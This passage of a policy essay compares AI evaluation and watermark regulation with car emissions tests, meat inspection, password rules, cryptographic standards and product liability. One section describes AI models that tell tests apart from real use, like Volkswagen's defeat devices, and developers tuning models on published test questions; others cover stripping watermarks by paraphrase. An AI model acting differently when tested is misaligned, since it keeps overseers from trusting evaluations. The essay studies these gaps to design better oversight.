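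Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued and won in December 2018, when the General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to change the limits (General Court of the European Union, *Press Release No 198/18*, 2018). The judges added that the difference was so large that nobody could tell from the road test whether a car met the standard. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, without deciding whether the factor was lawful (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 2/22*, 2022).

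A more demanding laboratory test for cars' carbon dioxide emissions and fuel use replaced the old one from September 2017. Among cars registered in Germany, the gap between official and real-world emissions under the new test rose from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. ICCT's *On the Way to ‘Real-World’ CO2 Values?* reports that official emissions across the fleet fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated road emissions fell by 15%. Almost all of the real reduction came from battery cars. The new test was better, but manufacturers' official figures soon began to diverge from road emissions, as they had under the old test.

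### What this means for AI evaluations

Like a carmaker running an emissions test, an AI developer that runs a required evaluation tests its product under set conditions and treats the result as a guide to its behaviour everywhere else. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. Volkswagen's employees deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests, and American law already banned such "defeat devices". A model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, so a ban on cheating would not solve the problem.

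The legal part of the gap between cars' test results and their performance on the road may be the closer parallel. Car makers used every tolerance in the test procedure, and a developer that tunes a model on published test questions is doing the same thing. Its scores would rise faster than the model's safety without anyone lying.

The best safeguard is to measure the gap between test results and performance in use. All new cars in the EU have had to carry fuel meters since January 2021, and the Commission must report each year on the difference between official and actual emissions. An AI regulator could require something similar for safety filters. If a filter missed 1% of harmful requests in the required test and 4% in a random sample of real traffic checked by reviewers, the developer would have to report both numbers. The second number would be rough, because privacy rules would limit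 who could read the sample and reviewers would overlook some cases. But it would reveal a widening gap long before an accident did.

Independent organisations measured higher driving resistance in cars than the manufacturers did. An outside evaluator should therefore choose an AI model's settings as well as the prompts, and keep some of the test questions secret. The researcher who exposed Volkswagen could test its cars on a public road, but outside researchers have no equivalent way to test a text watermark if access to its detector is restricted.

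Any tolerance needs a stated reason and a limit. If a regulator accepts a lower score in field tests than in the laboratory, the difference should reflect estimated measurement error. Otherwise a developer whose safeguard has weakened can use the allowance to hide the decline, and the regulator faces the problem the General Court identified.

### Turning "robust" into a test

The AI Act requires marks to be "robust", which leaves AI providers in about the same position as New Zealand's builders were with moisture. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that a company can adopt a weak watermark, describe it in the law's language and gain a reputation for responsibility, while nobody can show that it has fallen short. They call this symbolic compliance. They do not blame legislators for leaving out numerical requirements. The US Clean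 Air Act contains no pollution limits either, but it tells the EPA to set them. No organization has yet done the equivalent for watermarks.

They propose that a watermark detector should have to detect at least 90% of marked items after each of a named set of edits, and wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked items. For critical uses, the figures would be 95% and 0.1%. To show that such a rule is workable, they tested four published watermarks on 500 marked and 500 unmarked outputs each, after setting every detector to flag about 1% of unedited, unmarked items.

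| Watermark | Edit | Detected before edit | Detected after edit | Unmarked items flagged after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (text) | Paraphrase | 86.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| SynthID-Text (text) | Summary | 86.6% | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| AudioSeal (audio) | Faster playback | 100% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| AudioSeal (audio) | Added noise | 100% | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| PixelSeal (images) | JPEG compression | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
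| VideoSeal (video) | Added noise | 100% | 97.8% | 1.4% |

AudioSeal is robust to noise but useless after a change of speed, so a rule has to specify which edits a watermark must survive. It also has to set the false-positive rate after editing. The text detector wrongly flagged 27.5% of unmarked summaries, probably because a short text's score varies more by chance. It barely distinguished marked summaries from unmarked ones, but the detection rate alone would make the mark seem to have partly survived summarising.

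The stricter standard would need a larger test. A laboratory that checks 500 unmarked items and flags none can be fairly confident that the false-positive rate is below about 0.6%. It would need to check about 3,000, again flagging none, to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

For text, 90% is out of reach after paraphrasing, and Delbianco and colleagues explain why a stronger promise would not help. Besides the theorem that a capable attacker can remove any watermark, they cite a limit on every detector that tries to tell AI text from human text:

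A ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

Here A is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, and d measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If d is 0.2, no detector can have an A above 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A watermark increases d, and editing the text lowers it again.

They propose a way to state how much editing a mark survives. They simulated a simple version of Google's watermark and asked how many tokens an editor could replace at random before the detector caught fewer than 95% of marked texts, with 1% false positives. The limit was about 8% of the tokens in a 1,000-token text, 14% at 2,000 and 20% at 4,000. A provider that wrongly assumed its detector could ignore the damaged passages would claim 36% at 4,000 tokens, and a regulator could catch that error with a simple test.

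Under the proposal, a provider would publish a certificate before release showing how often the detector finds the watermark, how often it wrongly reports one and how often it gives no answer. The provider would give these rates for each language, length of text, and type and severity of edit. The certificate would also list the conditions under which the watermark fails. The detector would report that the evidence supports the presence of a watermark, does not support it or is inconclusive.

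The Commission's Code starts to require a mark at 200 tokens. At that length, the simulated detector confirmed only 24% of marked texts after an editor had replaced one token in ten, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens it confirmed 90%. The amount of editing assumed when setting up the detector matters as much as length. When a detector set up on unedited text was used on text with 15% of its tokens replaced, it returned "not supported" for between 80% and almost all of the marked texts, instead of the intended 10%.

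These results come from artificial text and random replacements, so they aren't direct evidence about paraphrase or translation. Delbianco and colleagues also see a perverse incentive in the Code. The Code lets providers restrict access to unreliable text detectors, so a provider that wants to keep outsiders from using its detector gains something if the detector is poor.

Images and text therefore need different duties. For images, legislators or regulators could write something like: *After each edit on the published list, the detector must recognise at least 90% of marked images and flag no more than 1% of unmarked ones. An independent laboratory chooses the images.* For text, a flat 90% threshold would put every provider in breach or make them all rely on the feasibility qualifier. The regulator could enforce a rule that requires the certificate and penalises a provider whose mark performs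 worse than its certificate states.

Even then, a provider can be held responsible only for its own output and the listed edits. In another experiment, Nemecek et al. (2025) had a second AI model paraphrase text that carried SynthID's watermark. The detection rate for that watermark fell from 82% to between 5% and 7%. When the second model added its own watermark, a detector found the new mark in about 40% of texts. If the second model adds no watermark, readers lose nearly all trace of AI, even though the first provider has done nothing wrong.

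### When a watermark should be replaced

A regulator also has to decide how far detection can fall before a provider must change its technique. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 items, of which 200 are AI-made and watermarked, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other 800.

| | Detector catches 95% | Detector catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items flagged | 190 | 80 |
| Other items flagged | 8 | 8 |
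| Share of flags that are correct | 96% | 91% |
| AI-made items not flagged | 10 | 120 |
| AI-made share of all unflagged items | about 1% | 13% |

A detection rate of 40% is close to what testers measured for Google's text watermark on unedited passages of 200 tokens. The platform would hardly notice the decline from its flags, because about nine in ten would still be right and wrongly flagged users would complain no more than before. But the chance that an unflagged item is AI-made would rise from about one in 80 to more than one in eight, so anyone who treats a missing flag as a sign of authenticity would be misled far more often.

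The trigger for replacement should therefore depend on missed items, not on wrong flags. If the regulator decides that at most 5% of unflagged items may be AI-made, the detector has to catch at least 79% of marked items. In general, with a share *s* of AI-made items, a false-positive rate *a* and a limit *m*, the minimum detection rate is

t = 1 − m(1 − a)(1 − s) / ((1 − m)s).

If half of the items were AI-made, the minimum would rise to 95%. A watermark could therefore become inadequate without weakening, just because people were posting more AI content, so the regulator should recalculate the threshold periodically.

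The platform cannot apply this trigger from its own traffic because it does not know which unflagged items are AI-made, so a laboratory has to submit items whose origin it knows. With 400 marked items, the laboratory could estimate the detection rate to within about four percentage points. If the measured rate were below 75%, the regulator could be confident that the true rate was under 79% and require a replacement. If it were between 75% and 83%, the laboratory would need to run a larger test.

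The trigger should also depend only on how well the technique itself works. Suppose 50 of the 200 AI-made items came from generators that add no watermark. Even a perfect detector would leave those 50 among 842 unflagged items, about 6% of them. Requiring providers to replace a working watermark would not bring that share below the limit, so the regulator would need to pursue the generators that do not mark their output.

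### When nobody can measure the outcome

Some outcomes are too rare or too poorly understood for regulators to set a threshold. Regulators cannot, for example, wait for an AI model to cause catastrophes and then count them. The usual alternative is a management-based rule such as California's SB 53.

American meat inspection shows what outcome-based standards can and cannot do. In 1993 an outbreak of *E. coli* from Jack in the Box restaurants killed four children and made about 400 people ill. Inspectors had been checking carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. From 1997 the government required meat plants to identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits at each one and monitor them. May describes two kinds of test that supported these controls. Government laboratories tested for *Salmonella* against enforceable standards. There was not enough science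 to set a standard for *E. coli*, so plants ran their own tests and inspectors mainly checked that they had done so.

Many inspectors lacked the training to judge the plans and were unsure whether their job was to approve a plan or only to verify that the plant followed it. A ConAgra beef plant had repeated contamination from January 2001 despite its safety system, but inspectors did not act. In summer 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak.

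This case suggests that a plan should come with whatever outcome tests are available, though it does not prove that the new system was worse than the old one, which could not have detected the bacteria either. Researchers could not have shown that pollution plans cut toxic releases from manufacturing plants if no one had measured the releases.

When a harm is too rare to count, regulators can measure its warning signs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot judge reactors by the number of meltdowns, so it tracks unplanned shutdowns and how often safety systems are unavailable. In a survey by Congress's auditors, however, 60% of the agency staff who responded thought that its new risk-based approach to oversight would reduce safety margins. For AI, comparable signs might be how many attempts testers need to get past a filter, or how often a model acts outside its permissions during monitored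 use.

A management-based rule is a reasonable fallback for dangerous capabilities, but a poor substitute for a threshold on image watermarks, because laboratories can already test those. A regulator that can reject weak plans, and has staff who can recognise them, would avoid the worst of what happened at ConAgra. The plan should also state in advance which test result will require the developer to replace a safeguard, so that an inspector can check whether the developer acted on it.

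## Updating through standards bodies

An outcome-based rule still needs someone to keep its tests and thresholds current, and legislatures are badly suited to that work. Many laws leave it to a technical body, such as NIST in the United States or CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. The law states the duty, the technical body specifies a way to meet it, and a citation links that specification to the law.

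*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) traces this division of labour through the EU's AI Act. Legislators set general duties, standards bodies and the Commission turn them into more specific requirements, and firms turn those into software and tests. People at each level can learn from experience and correct mistakes. A laboratory can replace unsuitable images in a robustness test, for example, and a committee can correct a standard's list of edits without amending the Act. But a single firm that finds a fault seldom has enough influence to change the rules, so somebody has to gather evidence from many firms. Standards committees are one place to do this.

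### What happens when a cited standard becomes obsolete

US federal agencies use static incorporation by reference. When an agency makes an outside standard binding, it approves one edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency amends its rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted many industry standards in 1971, and some of its rules still cite editions from the 1960s.

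Congress chose a dynamic citation for medicines. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act refers to the United States Pharmacopeia, a privately published book of quality standards, and its supplements. When the Pharmacopeia's committees change a purity test, the legal requirement changes without a vote in Congress.

In European product law, by contrast, following the standard is voluntary. A firm that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Union has a similar arrangement for online trust services, such as electronic signatures. Supervisors should presume that a provider complies if it follows the annex to the rules, but the provider may show compliance through other practices.

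| Citation | The standards body publishes a better edition | The cited technique fails and the body does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The old edition binds firms until the agency amends its rule. | Firms must keep using the technique. |
| Dynamic | The new edition binds firms at once. | Firms must keep using the technique. |
| Presumption of conformity | The old edition keeps its legal effect until the Commission changes the citation. | Firms may use another method if they can prove that it meets the law. |

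Only the presumption lets a firm decide on its own to drop a failed technique, but it gives the firm little reason to do so. A firm that switches to a better method loses the benefit of the doubt it had under the cited standard and has to produce its own evidence. The Commission can remove the advantage of staying with the standard by withdrawing the standard's legal effect, if someone persuades it to act.

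### Regular password changes

For decades, security experts told organisations to make people change their passwords every few months, so that an attacker who had stolen a password would soon lose access. Earlier NIST guidelines also recommended regular resets, according to *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this reasoning on the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina. They wrote a program that took an old password and tried the small changes people tend to make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or "dance#7" into "dance#78". In an offline attack, where the attacker has a stolen password file and can test guesses freely, the program guessed a later password from an earlier one in 41% of accounts,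 taking less than three seconds per account. In an online attack, where the attacker gets only a few guesses, it succeeded in 17% of accounts.

Users were also consistent, and the offline attack succeeded 63% of the time on accounts whose owners had made such changes before. Schneier's *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea* quotes an example from Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission. A user might change "tarheels#1" to "tArheels#1" and then to "taRheels#1", moving the capital letter along one place.

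These results weaken the case for forced changes but do not eliminate it. The program failed against 83% of accounts in the online attack, so changing the password would still have locked out many attackers, though a better program might have succeeded against more accounts. A later password change does not stop an attacker who does all the damage on the first day. Zhang and colleagues had no similar accounts without forced changes, so they could not test whether the policy also led people to choose weaker passwords.

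Evidence on that question is mixed. Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues surveyed workers about their password habits in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*. People who had to change their passwords did not report much of the riskier behaviour that critics feared, but their new passwords did not seem to be stronger than the old ones, which supporters had hoped for. The survey relied on self-reports, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied passwords that people had used.

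In June 2017 NIST changed its advice to say that websites and other services "SHOULD NOT" require periodic password changes, although they had to force a change if there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and that predictable changes create a false sense of security. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's next edition, turned the advice into a ban by changing "SHOULD NOT" to "SHALL NOT". It also requires at least 15 characters for a password used on its own, a check against a list of common or stolen passwords, and a limit on failed guesses. NIST therefore kept the aim of protecting accounts and replaced the technique.

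### Rules that kept the old practice

NIST's guidelines bind few organisations directly, and other rule-makers were slow to follow them. In January 2022 the White House told federal agencies to remove regular password changes from their systems within a year, in a memo quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), still required password changes every 60 days on public-facing portals until about the start of 2024, more than six years after NIST changed its advice. It ended the requirement after Oregon's social services department complained to Senator Ron Wyden's office that the rules were holding up its food-assistance website, according to FedScoop's *IRS changes public password policies to match NIST guidance*. In December 2024 the FBI's *Requirements Companion Document*, part of its security policy for criminal justice data, still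 required people to change one type of login credential every year.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which card companies founded, writes security requirements that merchants and their suppliers accept by contract. Its standard required users to change their passwords at least every 90 days. The Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) limits this rule to logins that rely on a password alone, and allows firms to analyse the security of accounts continuously instead. But the same revision added a 90-day rule, with the same alternative, for customers of service providers. That rule took effect on 31 March 2025, less than four months before NIST's ban.

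The PCI Security Standards Council (2023) said its advice differs from other bodies' partly because the standards protect different industries and information. That is a reasonable defence of the 90-day rule, since a thief may quietly use a stolen password for months and forced changes stop some thieves, but a weaker defence of extending the rule to more people after the evidence had turned against it. Firms subject to both sets of rules can avoid the conflict by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a security key, because the 90-day rule does not then apply.

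The European Union went further and wrote the old practice into a new law in October 2024, seven years after NIST had advised against it. The regulation requires cloud providers, online marketplaces and other digital companies to change login credentials "at predefined intervals". It sets no maximum interval, so a firm could choose a long one. The same annex also requires firms to use state-of-the-art methods as far as feasible. A company that followed NIST's advice could claim to meet this requirement while breaching the one on changing credentials.

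All these rules contained their own wording on password changes, so NIST's revision could not change them. If they had cited NIST's guideline dynamically, the requirement would have ended in June 2017. Instead, each organisation had to notice the revision, agree with it and rewrite its own text.

### Retiring an algorithm

Cryptographers expect their techniques to fail eventually, and NIST has the most developed system for retiring them. Its guideline on changing algorithms, SP 800-131A, gives each algorithm a status for each use, often with the date that status will change. A regulator could apply the same statuses to watermarks.

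| Status | Meaning in cryptography | Possible meaning for a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | NIST knows of no security risk if people use the algorithm as directed. | Providers may put the mark on new images. |
| Deprecated | People may use the algorithm but must accept some risk. | Providers may use the mark until a published date while they prepare another. |
| Legacy use | People may use the algorithm only to read or check data that it already protects. | Detectors must still recognise the mark, but new images need a different one. |
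| Disallowed | Nobody may use the algorithm to protect new data. | The mark no longer counts as compliance. |

NIST developed this system after it was slow to retire the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that NIST's predecessor adopted in 1977. DES had about 72 quadrillion (2⁵⁶) possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours by trying one after another. NIST limited DES to older systems in 1999 but did not withdraw it until May 2005, and agencies then had two more years to stop using it.

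NIST moved earlier with SHA-1, a function that condenses a file into a short code for use in digital signatures. A forger who finds two files with the same code can pass one off as the other. Finding such a pair should have taken about 2⁸⁰ attempts, but in 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues showed that it would take only about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. The next year NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, a deadline it later extended to the end of 2013. Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced the first matching pair in February 2017, three years after the extended deadline. In December 2022 NIST set 31 December 2030 as the end date for the remaining uses.

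Cryptographers can set end dates years ahead because they can estimate how quickly a cipher will weaken. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every two years, a cipher loses about one bit of strength every two years. NIST currently requires at least 112 bits of strength, and the 1998 machine would need about 460 trillion years to try 2¹¹² keys. Nobody can make a similar forecast for a watermark, because a new image editor may defeat it within weeks. A regulator could still use the labels, but would have to base the dates on regular tests.

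The EU also has a way to retire individual products. Under its cybersecurity certification scheme, a change in threats can lead to a new assessment of a product that has not changed. If the product fails, the certifier withdraws its certificate. Similarly, a watermark can stop working without changing if new editing tools can erase it.

Firms can also make replacement easier in advance. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that websites record which method they used to scramble each stored password, so they can move to a better one later. An AI provider could similarly record which watermark version it used in each period, which would help it meet the Code's requirement that a replacement detector recognise older content.

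### When the standards body is wrong

In June 2006 NIST published four approved methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of them, Dual EC DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. It starts from a secret number *s* and two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step it computes

output = x(sQ)

next s = x(sP)

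where x takes one coordinate of a point. Anyone who chose the points so that P = dQ, and kept *d*, could recover sQ from the output and multiply it by *d*. The result is sP, which gives the next secret number and so every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but this leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST guideline, could hold a secret number that would let them predict its output. They did not accuse the NSA of keeping such a number, and nobody has since proved publicly that it did. NIST left the method in its guideline. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within a week NIST advised people to stop using Dual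 EC DRBG, and it removed the method from its guidance in 2014. Firms could switch at once because the guideline already listed three other methods.

The password case is the best argument for dynamic citation and this case is the best argument against it, because dynamic citation brings every revision into force sooner, whether it is good or bad. Suppose an agency takes five years to adopt each new edition, and one revision in 20 contains a serious mistake that nobody notices during those years. Dynamic citation then gives the public five extra years each of 19 good revisions and one bad one. It is worth using unless the bad revision does more than 19 times as much harm in a year as a good one does good. A better rule on password changes brings modest gains, whereas a secret flaw in encryption could expose a whole government, so dynamic citation suits password rules much better than encryption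 standards.

A legislature could reduce the risk by making each new edition binding after 18 months unless the regulator objects. Shumow and Ferguson gave their warning 14 months after NIST published the generator, so an attentive regulator would have had time to object. Withdrawals should take effect immediately, since a firm loses little by abandoning a suspect method when others are available.

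### Late standards for AI

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems rely on the presumption of conformity. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the equivalent body for electrical technology, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

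The Commission had first proposed that the duties start a few months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates alone, which was the better choice. If a duty begins only when a standard is ready, a committee can postpone the law by working slowly, and some of its members work for companies that would benefit from the delay.

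A missing standard does not always delay a duty. The marking duty also lacked a harmonised standard, yet it applied to new systems on schedule. The Commission's Code filled part of the gap, although following it does not bring a presumption of conformity. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues treat the AI Office as a standard-setter when it develops such codes. The Office also enforces the rules for general-purpose models and advises the Commission on changes, so it may have to judge whether methods it helped choose have failed.

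C2PA, the one metadata standard that fits the Code, belongs to a private coalition and cannot become a harmonised standard unless a European standards body adopts it. California requires hidden marks to follow widely accepted industry standards, which works like a dynamic citation but names no standard. If C2PA publishes a safer edition, the legal requirement will change once enough companies have adopted it, and nobody can say exactly when that is. A law that named the standard and set a changeover date would avoid this uncertainty.

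The Code's interoperability deadline of 2 February 2027 creates a similar need. If the signatories agree on a common way to query one another's detectors, someone will have to maintain it, number its versions and announce when old versions stop working. Otherwise a company could update its detector and leave journalists unable to check its older images.

### Whether a standard should contain numbers

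Companies complain that vague duties make it hard to invest. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that legal certainty should be the long-term aim, but argue that nobody can remove all uncertainty in advance. They think some uncertainty is useful because developers, auditors and regulators need room to work out what a general requirement means in practice, and they lose the chance to learn if a standard settles the question too early.

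This argument is convincing for robustness thresholds, since the evidence on watermarks changes every few months. It is much weaker for file formats and vocabulary, where firms mainly need to agree with one another. A standard could therefore cover shared elements such as definitions, test procedures and the format for providers' results, but leave out the thresholds.

A fixed number in a standard gives firms certainty only for as long as it remains adequate, so leaving numbers out may reduce certainty less than it seems to. In 2017 NIST suggested at least 10,000 rounds of computation for one common method of scrambling stored passwords. In the 2025 edition, NIST gives no such figure and tells services to make the process as computationally demanding as is practical, and more so as computers improve. A firm that had built its compliance around 10,000 rounds would have had to redo that work,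 even though the instruction to scramble passwords had not changed.

If a standard left out numbers altogether, a provider whose detector catches 80% of edited images would not know whether it had complied, so the presumption of conformity would be worth little. Keeping the numbers in a separate document solves most of this problem. Both the 2017 and the 2025 editions of NIST's identity guideline set the minimum strength by reference to the "latest revision" of SP 800-131A, and give the current figure as 112 bits. NIST can therefore raise the minimum without revising the identity guideline. A standard for watermarks could likewise refer to a separate short list of required detection rates, with a date on which each rate takes effect.

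### Objections to standards bodies

Large firms have the most influence over standards because they can afford to send engineers to committee meetings for years, which small firms and consumer groups usually cannot. Companies that help design a metadata format also gain when a law requires it, whether or not it is the best available.

Public comment helps, but it did not prevent the Dual EC failure. Competition between designs offers better protection. In 1997, NIST opened a public contest to choose the successor to DES. Teams from several countries submitted 15 designs, and a Belgian design won in 2000. The teams tried to break one another's designs and had a strong motive to publish any weakness they found. A standards body could require each watermark design to survive a similar contest before approving it. The body also needs its own experts. After the Dual EC affair, outside reviewers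 urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA.

Another objection is that citing a standard in legislation lets unelected people write part of the law. Static citation addresses this in principle, because a public official approves each edition, but the official may then leave an obsolete edition in place for decades. The European presumption addresses it by leaving firms free to choose another method, but the standard is still close to compulsory for a small company that cannot afford to prove its own method is as good. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

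People may also have to pay to read these rules, since standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling copies. This can delay the discovery of a failure, because independent researchers cannot check a required method against a document they cannot read. In September 2023 a US federal appeals court in Washington allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that US law incorporates. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two non-profit groups that had asked the Commission for four toy safety standards, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. NIST avoids the problem by publishing its guidelines free, at public expense. Governments could pay for free access to any standard they cite, which would replace some of the lost sales.

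Standards bodies are also slow. According to NIST (2025), the latest revision of its identity guidelines took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. NIST banned forced password changes fifteen years after the study by Zhang and colleagues. But it warned people off Dual EC DRBG only a week after newspapers reported on the NSA. A warning is faster than a replacement because it requires only enough evidence against the old method, not agreement on a new one. Lawmakers should therefore give standards bodies a separate, faster procedure for downgrading a technique. If European bodies fail to deliver an AI standard, the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself.

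## What firms owe while a failed technique is still required

A standards body can warn against a bad method within days, but the warning does not change a law that requires the method. Suppose researchers show that ordinary editing erases the watermark a law prescribes. Companies must still embed it, even if their engineers know of a better design that the law does not accept. If a detector then misses a fake that hurts someone, the victim may sue the company for having kept the prescribed watermark.

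Companies can often keep the required mark and add a better one, though this costs money and somewhat reduces image quality. Adding a second technique does not help when the required one is itself a hazard. Greyhound disconnected its antilock devices for this reason before NHTSA conceded that workshops could do so. A firm in that position needs a lawful way to stop using the required technique.

### Permission to use something better

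The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can enforce only the editions of industry standards that its rules cite, according to OSHA's *Incorporation by reference*, so an employer who follows a newer edition is technically in breach. In a letter about such cases, OSHA (1989) explained that if the employer's method protects workers at least as well, the breach is "de minimis" and brings no citation or fine.

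The employer takes this step at its own risk, because an inspector judges the newer method only afterwards. To be sure beforehand, it can apply for a variance, which is formal permission to depart from a standard. In aviation, when the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues a directive specifying how owners must fix it. Anyone may propose another method, but the FAA must approve it before it is used. Prior approval makes sense where a bad substitute could kill people. For a watermark, a company could switch first and then send the regulator its test results, since a poor replacement would do little harm in the weeks before someone read them.

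An equivalence clause also needs a fixed benchmark. Lee and Cho could detect the Tree-Ring watermark in only 6% of images after five successive edits. A substitute that could be detected in 7% would protect the public "at least as well" and still be useless. The clause should compare the substitute with what lawmakers expected the technique to achieve, such as detection in 90% of edited images. The FAA's rule avoids this problem because it requires an acceptable level of safety, regardless of how well the original fix worked.

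A regulator can also announce that it will not enforce the requirement for now. This takes effect at once, but a company that relies on the announcement is still breaking the law. The regulator may change its mind, and private claimants and other authorities can still act. Lenience can last much longer than anyone intended. OSHA's noise rule requires employers to make workplaces quieter, where feasible, before they rely on ear protection. Yet OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, citing guidelines from 1983, lets many employers rely on ear protection and a hearing conservation programme unless noise levels approach 100 decibels. Workers who read only the rule would therefore expect more noise reduction than inspectors enforce.

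A formal suspension takes longer but is clearer, because it lifts the duty for everyone until a set date. It should cover only the marking of new content, so that companies keep running the detectors that recognise older files.

### Reporting a known failure

The provider will often be the first to know that its technique has failed. American car makers must tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. Under a similar rule for AI marks, the report should also go to other companies that use the same design, since their marks probably have the same fault.

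Companies can have a financial reason not to report that a required technique has failed. Suppose reporting a failure costs a company 10 in repairs and bad publicity, and a regulator that discovers a hidden failure will fine it 50. Staying silent is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 20%. The chance may well be lower than that for a text watermark whose detector is open only to approved groups. The regulator could raise the fine, or make reporting cheaper by promising not to penalise the failure itself while the company replaces the technique. If that promise cut the cost of reporting to 4, the threshold would fall to 8%.

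Rules that depend on what a company knows can discourage it from looking for evidence of failure. OSHA does not normally cite an employer for exposing workers to a chemical below the legal limit, even if the exposure exceeds a stricter limit that experts recommend. Its manual allows an exception when inspectors can document that the employer knows the legal standard fails to protect workers from the hazard it addresses. The exception is fair, since an employer who knows that workers are in danger should not be able to use compliance as a defense. But it also makes an employer who never looks for evidence less likely to be cited than one who does. Firms that must report failures should therefore also have to test for them.

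### Compliance as a defence in American courts

A company that followed the rule will argue that it should not be liable for doing so. The US vehicle safety statute seems to rule out this defense, because a car maker that meets the federal standards can still be liable under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims. But two Supreme Court decisions about Standard 208, the crash-protection rule at issue in *State Farm*, reached opposite results on whether such claims could proceed.

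Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no airbag, and she argued that Honda had been negligent in not fitting one. Honda had complied with the 1984 version of the standard, which let makers choose among automatic devices and, for that model year, required them in only one new car in ten. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected her claim. They found that the Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices, partly to learn which worked best and partly to avoid a public backlash against airbags. A state-law duty to fit airbags in every car would have obstructed that plan, so federal law pre-empted, or overrode, it.

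Thanh Williamson died in 2002 when another vehicle hit her family's 1993 Mazda minivan head on. She was wearing only a lap belt in a rear aisle seat, while two relatives with lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The 1989 federal standard let manufacturers install either kind of belt in that seat, but in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the family to sue. The Department of Transportation had thought lap-and-shoulder belts safer and did not seek a mix of belt types. It had left the choice open mainly because it thought the safer belts were not worth their cost in those seats. Many federal safety rules rest on similar judgements, and if each one barred lawsuits, those minimum standards would become maximums.

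Honda and Mazda had both complied with a standard that offered a choice, but the lawsuits against them came out differently because the regulator had offered the choice for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the Williamsons could sue but objected to the test, which makes judges work out what officials were thinking some 20 years earlier. A regulator can remove most of this uncertainty by stating in the rule whether it needs companies to make different choices from one another. But if a regulator wanted several watermark designs in use so that it could compare them, saying so could protect the company that had picked the worst one from lawsuits.

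Neither case involved a technique that the law required without allowing an alternative. Medicine labels are a closer parallel. In 2009 the Court let a patient sue a brand-name drug maker under state law over an inadequate warning, because the company could have strengthened its label without waiting for approval. In 2011 it ruled that patients could not bring such suits against makers of generic drugs, because federal law required them to copy the brand-name label. Both rulings depended on whether the company could lawfully have improved its warning on its own.

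Pre-emption arises only when a federal rule conflicts with state law, and California's marking requirement is state law. In an ordinary state claim, complying with a safety statute is evidence that a company acted reasonably, but a jury can still decide that it should have done more.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving negligence. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

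Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost data they did not use for work. They cannot claim for a damaged reputation, or for money lost to a scam if they suffered no other harm. These are the most likely harms from a convincing fake, so most people harmed by a failed watermark would have to rely on other national laws.

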